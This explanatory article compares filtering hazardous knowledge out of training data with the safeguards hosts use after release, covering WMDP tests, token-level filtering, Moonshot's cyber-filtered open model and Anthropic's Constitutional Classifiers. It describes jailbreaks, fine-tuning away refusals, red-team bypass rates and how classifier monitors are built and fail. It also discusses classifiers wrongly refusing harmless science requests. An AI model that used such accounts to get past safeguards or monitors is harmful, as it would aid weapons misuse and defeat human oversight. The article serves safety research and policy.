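# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data: hosted models compared with open-weight models

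## What filtering is, and how hosted and open-weight release differ

Pretraining data filtering is a way to keep a language model from learning about a dangerous subject. Before training starts, the developer removes documents or passages on that subject, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to attack a power grid, from the training text. Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop people from getting at it. Researchers and companies disagree over whether the benefits of filtering outweigh its drawbacks. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the developer keeps the finished model on its own servers and sells access or publishes it for anyone to download.

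### What pretraining puts into a model

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, sets the weights using an enormous collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering for open models, reports that current collections hold at least hundreds of millions of documents. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word fragment, or token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, style and many facts, but not as a list that someone could open and edit. A model that predicts virology papers well has learned virology, and that knowledge is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

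At this stage the model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Some of these examples show the model refusing a harmful request, and after enough of them it will refuse to answer a question about bomb-making.

Fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. In a 2023 study quoted at the start of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It adds a thin layer, which they call a "wrapper", over those capabilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". A little more training on a task that needs the hidden capability brings it back.

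Filtering matters once somebody gets past a model's refusals, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat its safety training. The blog post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that a would-be bomb-maker would probably get little help from a model that had never learned about bombs, even one that answered every request. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts a developer's options by what happens to the hazardous capability. The developer can restrict access to it with a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens what users send and what the main model answers; try to remove it after pretraining; or keep it from forming by filtering the training data.

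### How a filter works

No team of biologists can read hundreds of millions of documents, and running a large language model over all of them would be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a cheap, crude test to narrow down the documents that a better test had to check.

The crude test is a simple program that searches every document for about 6,000 terms fairly specific to hazardous biology. A language model extracted these terms from some 24,000 scientific papers on the subject. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, roughly nine in ten, go into the training set without further review.

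A word list cannot separate weapons manuals from hospital leaflets, because both mention pathogens. The remaining documents therefore go to a classifier, a small model that the team trained on examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is hazardous, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

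The documents that filtering removes are mostly scientific. If the developer trained only on what was left, the model would see a smaller share of scientific text and might be worse at biology in general. In one version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that had been flagged by the word list but had passed the classifier. These are sensible replacements because they use similar vocabulary to the removed documents but contain different information.

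Each step involves a judgement about which error is worse. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also discards more harmless biology. A strict developer can skip the classifier and discard everything the word list catches. The method should also suit the target. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse such techniques, observes that keyword matching is well suited to removing specific facts or events, while abstract concepts call for a model-based filter and more skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens, so that a document can lose its hazardous parts and keep the rest. Filtering can also be applied to data other than prose. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans, other animals and plants.

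### Dual-use knowledge, and a test that avoids the real thing

Filtering is controversial because most dangerous text is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work, such as vaccine research, but could also serve serious harm. For example, gene therapy depends on viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers have altered to carry genes into cells, and the same engineering skills are useful to someone who wants to modify a pathogen. The overlap is even greater in computer security, because the person who defends a network has to understand how an attacker would break in. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes an alternative to filtering, explains that hazardous and benign material are hard to separate in such fields because they share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. Improving a filter's word list will not solve this problem.

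To find out whether a filter has worked, researchers need to measure what the model knows about weapons. Publishing a test that asks for this knowledge directly, along with its answers, would give attackers a guide. Most of this research now uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

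The questions cover stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, chosen in three ways:

- Some cover a precursor. Published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible comes before the design of new ones, so a model that knows nothing of the former should struggle with much of the latter.
- Others cover a neighbour, a topic that lies close to the sensitive one without crossing into it.
- The rest cover a component. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can test one part without describing the whole.

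A typical biology question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any gene therapist could answer.

A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Even the inference from a low score depends on how closely the test's proxy questions track the hazardous knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues add that the test measures only factual knowledge, whereas biological risk may involve other abilities, such as interpreting images or operating tools.

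### The range of release modes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, lists seven degrees of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free of restrictions. Four release arrangements matter for filtering. They differ in who can alter the model, who can see how people use it, and what the developer can do after discovering a mistake.

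| Release mode | Who can change the model? | Who can watch its use? | Can the developer correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The developer | The developer | Yes. A fix reaches every user, and the developer can close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | The developer, and customers within limits that the developer sets | The developer, which can also inspect the customers' training data | Yes. The developer can also shut down a customer's altered version |
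| Weights shared with selected parties | Every party that holds a copy | Each holder, for its own copy | Only in part. The developer can send a new version but cannot be sure that the old copies are gone |
| Public weights | Anyone | Only whoever runs the copy | No. Old copies stay in circulation |

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests, and never hold the weights. The developer can therefore update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage or switch the system off, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found people using its hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards,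 according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, so the developer is not the only one who can change it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training this way. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise note that closed models raise similar problems once customers can fine-tune them. Unlike with open-weight release, however, the altered model still runs on the host's machines, so the host can find it and turn it off.

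As a compromise, a developer can share weights only with a chosen group, such as academic laboratories. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers such gating unreliable as a technical barrier because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients pass the files on. It still hinders casual misuse somewhat. To show how quickly a developer can lose control, she cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted model, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Any hosted model's weights could also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

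An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but the term is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and code. Publishing weights lets researchers study the model directly, hospitals run it without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of a small language adapt it to their needs. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

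Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A download site can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Licence terms give developers only weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users used Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban in the licence. Releasing a model in stages, to larger and larger groups, can reveal flaws before the full release, but the full release is still irreversible.

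Anyone who has the weights can leave out external screening and modify the model itself. They can fine-tune away its refusals or train it on the material that a filter removed, so filtering offers no absolute guarantee either. Its value depends on how much data, computing and skill it takes to restore the missing knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, acknowledges that malicious parties could enhance a model's harmful capabilities and says that testing before release should cover the ways they could feasibly do so.

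### The dispute

In a statement quoted in Goldman's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), OpenAI says it screened the data for its open-weight models with the filters it had made for GPT-4o, a hosted model. Critics of filtering would object that removing dual-use text also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers and network defenders. They would add that the protection is weak, since a filtered model may keep much of the dangerous ability and a determined user may supply the rest. On this view, a host does better to leave the knowledge in and control who can get at it. Proponents answer that such control ends once the weights are public, and that a safeguard that makes misuse harder after that is worth having even if it is imperfect. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information but still consider it the safer option, because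 safeguards added after pretraining fail so easily. The loss to science seems the same in either release mode, but the value of the protection depends on what else stands in a misuser's way. This leaves open whether a filter that makes little sense for a hosted model could be justified for an open one.

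## How much dangerous ability filtering removes, and what else it takes away

Critics claim that a filtered model keeps too much dangerous ability and loses too much useful science. Researchers can check both claims before anyone tampers with the weights. They train two models from scratch in the same way, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, and give both the same tests.

### Removing whole documents

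Anthropic made this comparison for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) first needed a classifier that could find the hazardous documents and used little enough compute to run over the whole training set. The design that needed the least compute looked for names from a list of hazardous terms. Another learned which words and word pairs were typical of harmful text. A third compared how well a model trained on weapons text and an ordinary model predicted each document. If the weapons model did much better, the document was probably about weapons. The two most accurate designs used language models as judges. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, flagged documents that matched a written description of harmful content. The other used a much smaller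 model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The team had no labelled documents for testing these designs, so they had Claude write some. The harmless documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones answered questions from the WMDP test. The large model reached an F1 score of 0.96 on this set and the small one 0.94. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are actually harmful. A perfect score is 1.) Running the large model over everything would have taken too much computation, so the team tried it as a second step after the small one. Unexpectedly, a model trained on data that had passed through both steps did slightly better on the hazard test than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote.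 Whatever the reason, a classifier's score on synthetic examples is a poor guide to how well it works as a filter.

The researchers filtered with the small classifier alone and trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models in a pair got the same amount of text. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 percentage points.

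Anthropic's summary describes this as a 33% reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The difference comes from guessing. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing should still get about 25% right. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting the guessing level is reasonable, because a model with no relevant knowledge can still guess. But dividing by such a small number makes the result imprecise. Within the stated margins, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

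Even the unfiltered model knew little. Assuming a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered one about 8. Neither would have been much use to a weapons maker. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove some knowledge from a model that has little, but it is weaker evidence of what filtering would do to a model that would otherwise know most of the answers.

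At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose and code prediction, mathematics, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also found no significant drop on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, where a filter that removed too much would do the most damage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no noticeable loss on tests unrelated to the filtered material. Anthropic later decided against filtering, although its experiment had shown that a document filter need not make a model worse in general.

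These tests could still miss losses that matter to specialists. A model can answer general exam questions about cells and chemical bonds without knowing enough virology to help a vaccine researcher. Some WMDP questions cover dual-use knowledge, so part of the drop in WMDP scores may also reflect a loss of knowledge useful to science.

### Removing single tokens

Whole documents may be too large a unit to filter, because a model can learn from short passages within them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. A document filter has to either leave such phrases in or discard a lot of unrelated text with them.

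Rathi and Radford instead had a classifier label individual tokens and tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences readable but may let the model learn something about the filtered subject from reading the flagged tokens in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

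The pair could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted to make a model bad at medicine while keeping it good at biology. They first trained models with 521 million parameters (weights), using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of ability in medicine.

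After filtering, the paper's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. The models also did badly at writing their own answers to health questions. The paper reports a tenfold fall in correctness from token filtering in one passage and a fall of up to twentyfold in another. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a weaker effect on these answers.

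The paper reports a "7000× compute slowdown" for token removal, where compute means the amount of calculation used in training. As unfiltered models get more compute, their errors in predicting medical text fall along a fairly regular curve. Rathi and Radford used this curve to find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to match the error of their largest filtered model. For token removal, it needs about one seven-thousandth of the compute used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, it needs about one-thirtieth.

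An attacker would not necessarily need 7,000 times the original training compute to undo the filter, because someone with the weights could fine-tune the model on medical text. How much compute that takes has to be measured separately. The exact factor is also uncertain. The models in the study span about two orders of magnitude of compute, while 7,000 is nearly four, so the figure appears to rely on extending the curve well below the smallest model.

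The trend may matter more than the number. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because extra compute improved the filtered models' medical ability more slowly than the unfiltered models'. If that continues, experiments on small models understate how effective filtering could be on the much larger models that companies release. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt.

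Filtering could also make a model harder to control, because a model with no training data on a subject might fail to recognise the questions it is supposed to refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

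The proposed explanation for the good result is that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. But filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease because both were unfamiliar, so a developer could not easily get such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

### Narrow and broad filters

A stricter filter removes more hazardous documents, but it can also discard many more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are hazardous. A narrow filter that catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless documents discards only 990 harmless documents, but it leaves 5,000 hazardous ones in the training data. A broad filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones leaves only 500 hazardous documents, but it discards 49,500 harmless ones,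 which is more than four-fifths of everything it removes.

The documents a filter wrongly flags come mostly from sciences close to weapons research, because subjects like cookery and case law are easy to tell apart from it. Losing 5% of a collection may not hurt a model much if the loss is spread evenly, but these losses are concentrated in a few fields. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the damage was mainly to chemistry and biology. Such a loss would barely lower the model's score on a general exam, but people who work in those fields would notice it.

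Larger models may lose less useful knowledge to filtering. A very broad filter can remove nearly all the hazardous text and most, but not all, of the useful text around it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models learned more of the useful material from the remaining text and came closer to the goal of being good at biology and bad at medicine. The broadest filters still made the models worse in all areas, and using a larger model requires spare compute.

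A better classifier would help more directly. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best token classifier already disagreed about 11% of the time with their reference labels, which were themselves imperfect. But better labels can only help so much, because the classifier identifies text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. A paper on protein folding may make a model better at virology without mentioning a virus, and a virology filter will let it through.

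Medicine may also be unusually easy to filter out. It has its own journals, exams and vocabulary, and a clinical trial report seldom looks like a paper on plant genetics. Dangerous virology is not so distinct from the rest of virology, so a filter that removes medicine with little loss of other biology could remove noticeably more harmless knowledge when applied to virology.

### A cyber filter on a very large open model

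Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried something similar with computer security on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It introduced the model on 24 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely.

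According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general text used for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training) and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Removing the exercises went beyond filtering text because it also took away the model's practice. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so the cuts could not remove whatever K3 had already learned about security in its original pretraining.

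Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

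Blind guessing will not produce a working exploit, so there is no guessing level to subtract as there was in Anthropic's experiment. The filter removed 9.5 points out of 90.5, or about a tenth of the measured ability. Although the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, a model that breaks four out of five targets is still a capable tool for an attacker. The Indian Express reports that, by Moonshot's account, the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.

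Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." The company's score table, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, supports the claim that models better at cyberattacks already existed. ExploitBench and ExploitGym in this table also test the ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

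| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the cuts | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | no score |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | no score |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | no score |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | no score | no score | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they went up on the download site Hugging Face on Wednesday 4 November, under a licence that lets users modify and fine-tune the model. IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Even the compressed version is too large for a single consumer machine, so few people can run the model at home, though an organisation with rented servers would have less trouble.

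The comparison between 90.5% and 81.0% comes from Moonshot alone, and The Indian Express notes that nobody had verified it independently. Publishing the filtered model's weights lets outsiders check the 81.0% figure, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the 90.5% figure.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, independently assessed K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, using ExploitBench and other tests (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Moonshot's ExploitBench score of 74.7 for K3.1 Pro comes from a different tester and perhaps different settings, so the difference between the two models' scores is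 not a reliable measure of improvement. Still, a gap that large is consistent with Moonshot's admission that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, even after filtering. General training apparently added more cyber ability than the filter removed.

### Why cyber skill is harder to separate

Making a biological weapon requires particular facts about organisms and laboratory methods. A model that has never read them will struggle to work them out from general biology, because many come from experiments. Much of the skill in breaking into a computer, however, is ordinary programming skill. An attacker reads unfamiliar code, works out what it will do with unexpected input, writes a small program to test the idea and corrects the program when it fails. Every collection of good programming text and exercises teaches these skills.

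The target software also provides much of the information that a filter might have removed. In Moonshot's test, the model had the source code. When an attack program fails, it can produce an error message within seconds, and the model can then try again. In biology, finding out whether a change to a virus worked takes a laboratory and much more time.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how far general problem-solving can take a model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute had hardened against attack, without planting any weaknesses for the models to find. Two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. Both took control of the protected research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always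 failed. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. They used cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals, all standard parts of a computer science degree.

The result is limited because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake made the models' starting position easier than intended. The institute also did not compare filtered with unfiltered models, so we cannot tell how much security texts in the training data contributed to the successful attacks. But the successful models' methods look much more like good engineering than recalled attack recipes, and a filter that looks for attack recipes would not remove the engineering knowledge behind those methods.

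This is one plausible explanation for the 81% that K3.1 Pro still solved. Two others are that K3 had already learned a good deal about security in pretraining, or that Moonshot's filter missed some of the material it was meant to remove. Earlier and more careful filtering could help in those two cases, but it would do little about ability that comes from programming itself. Moonshot's published comparison cannot show how much each cause contributed.

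Legitimate users also lose more from a broad filter here, because defenders need much of what attackers know. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. K3.1 Pro remained strong at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic coding tasks, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Maier gives no score on such tasks for the version without the cuts, so it is hard to say what programmers lost. To push the 81% much lower, a developer would probably also have to remove text about operating systems, networks and debugging, which would leave a coding model of little use to its intended users.

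## Hosted models: the safeguards that could replace filtering

Moonshot had to decide how much hacking knowledge to leave in K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. A company that hosts its model can leave the knowledge in and tighten access controls later if they prove too weak. Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, argued in a post on X that such controls suit Anthropic better than filtering. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Anthropic had not published enough evidence to settle the question and that the argument does not apply to open models.

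### What a host can do after release

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. They are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the first version of the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that such people would need a great deal of help, which its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts at dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company is therefore less worried about a single answer getting past the safeguards than about a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them on most questions in a subject and could support a project of that length.

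A long project also gives the host time to notice misuse. One classifier blocks hazardous exchanges as they happen, and slower ones check stored conversations afterwards. The slower classifiers can be more accurate because they don't have to keep up with a live chat, but they detect a problem only after the user has the answer. The host can then close the account, as Anthropic did with the people it caught in 2026. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and it hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys.

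According to Anthropic, the company can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak. One technique is to have a language model write many variations on the attack and to train a classifier on them. This helps most against close copies of the original attack and somewhat less against attacks that differ from it. A flaw in the basic design can take weeks or months to fix.

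A host can also give some customers access to knowledge that it blocks for others, whereas filtering removes that knowledge for everyone. If a vaccine developer needs answers that the classifiers would block, Anthropic can check by hand that the organisation is legitimate, keeps its systems secure and has followed the rules in the past. It can then lift some of the blocks for that customer, continue to monitor its use, and restore the blocks if something looks wrong.

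A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to a footnote, passing this test might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with released weights because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. Anthropic gives the same warning about hosted models that untrusted customers can fine-tune without supervision.

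### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its classifier safeguards Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses these rules to write many sample questions and answers, some harmful and some harmless. Anthropic then translates the samples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden subject in many forms. Anthropic also adds harmless questions written by a contractor to teach the classifier what to allow.

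The original system used two classifiers. One screened the user's question, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it and could stop it at any point.

Anthropic's filtering experiment used closely related classifiers to judge training documents instead of conversations. Mistakes are easier to correct in a classifier safeguard than in a filter. If a filter misses a body of hazardous text, the model learns it, and fixing the filter helps only the next model the developer trains from scratch. The developer can fix a gap in a classifier safeguard by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifier, which is far smaller than the main model. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents this flexibility as a main advantage of the method, since developers can update the rules as new threats appear.

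### The first tests, in early 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting people to break it. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the top prize of $15,000. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much compute to be practical.

A revised version did better on both counts. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on it, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

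In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of its classifier-guarded system to the public for a week and challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapons maker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally repair them after a successful attack.

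Anthropic estimates that the four needed about 50 hours each on average, and that none needed less than 33. That would deter a curious user, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who, on Anthropic's assumptions, expects to spend months on a weapon. Protection then depends largely on whether the host notices the failed attempts during those hours, and how quickly it repairs the classifiers if the successful method spreads.

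### A cheaper and stronger version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor to this system. Wei led part of the work, so in his post he was recommending a method he had helped build. Further testing had revealed ways past the old design, which used separate classifiers to judge questions and answers. The team replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

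To reduce the compute needed, they split the screening into two stages. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that multiplies numbers Claude already computes while producing an answer by learned weights and adds up the results. The total is a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe takes almost no extra compute, so it can screen everything. When the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the separate model. The two tend to make different mistakes, and together they catch more harmful exchanges than either does alone.

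Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk bypass if it got answers to more than five of the questions and they scored each of those answers as at least half as complete as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Extra compute (old design = 100) |
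|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design's clearest improvement is its lower cost. It adds about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier does, and Anthropic estimates that it would raise the cost of running Claude Opus 4 by roughly 1%. Cost is therefore no longer much of a reason for a host to go without screening.

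The evidence on robustness is weaker because the estimated bypass rate rests on a single bypass. If the final design were no better than the old one, testers would have found about 3.7 bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The testers' skills, the questions and the prizes also varied between rounds. The final design is probably stronger than the old one, but these counts cannot show that it is stronger than the two designs in between.

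Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage version without the probe had also survived its bug bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme later broke it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone may well break the final design too. A successful bypass can make the model's answers worse, though. One method the team tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on a test of advanced science from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The team is not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

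Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of early 2025. In the team's own comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one. Still, 0.05% is only one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

The average refusal rate does not show who gets refused. Suppose that one request in 100 concerns biology and that all the refusals fall on those requests. Biologists would then have one in 20 of their biology requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish a rate for biologists, but they found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Filtering the training data causes a similar problem, but one that is harder to fix. A host can exempt a biologist from the classifier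 within days of a complaint, but it cannot quickly teach the model virology that it never learned.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a two-stage screening system like Anthropic's, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines them.

### Wei's case against filtering

Wei began his post by conceding that filtering has an advantage few other safeguards offer. If a model knew little about dangerous subjects, its host would not have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights. Anthropic had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided against it.

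His first reason was that when Anthropic removed only text directly related to these weapons, the model's abilities in the area fell only slightly. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry from the training data that the model would become much less useful to scientists. He was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss. Anthropic (2025) gives examples of the scientific uses at stake. Benchling, which makes laboratory software, uses Claude to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni uses it to speed up the analysis of biological data.

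Wei also wrote that models increasingly use tools to search for information and do their own research, so they depend less on what they learned in training. He said Anthropic had tried to filter this kind of material too, but had not gained enough assurance against misuse. He expected the problem to grow as models became better researchers.

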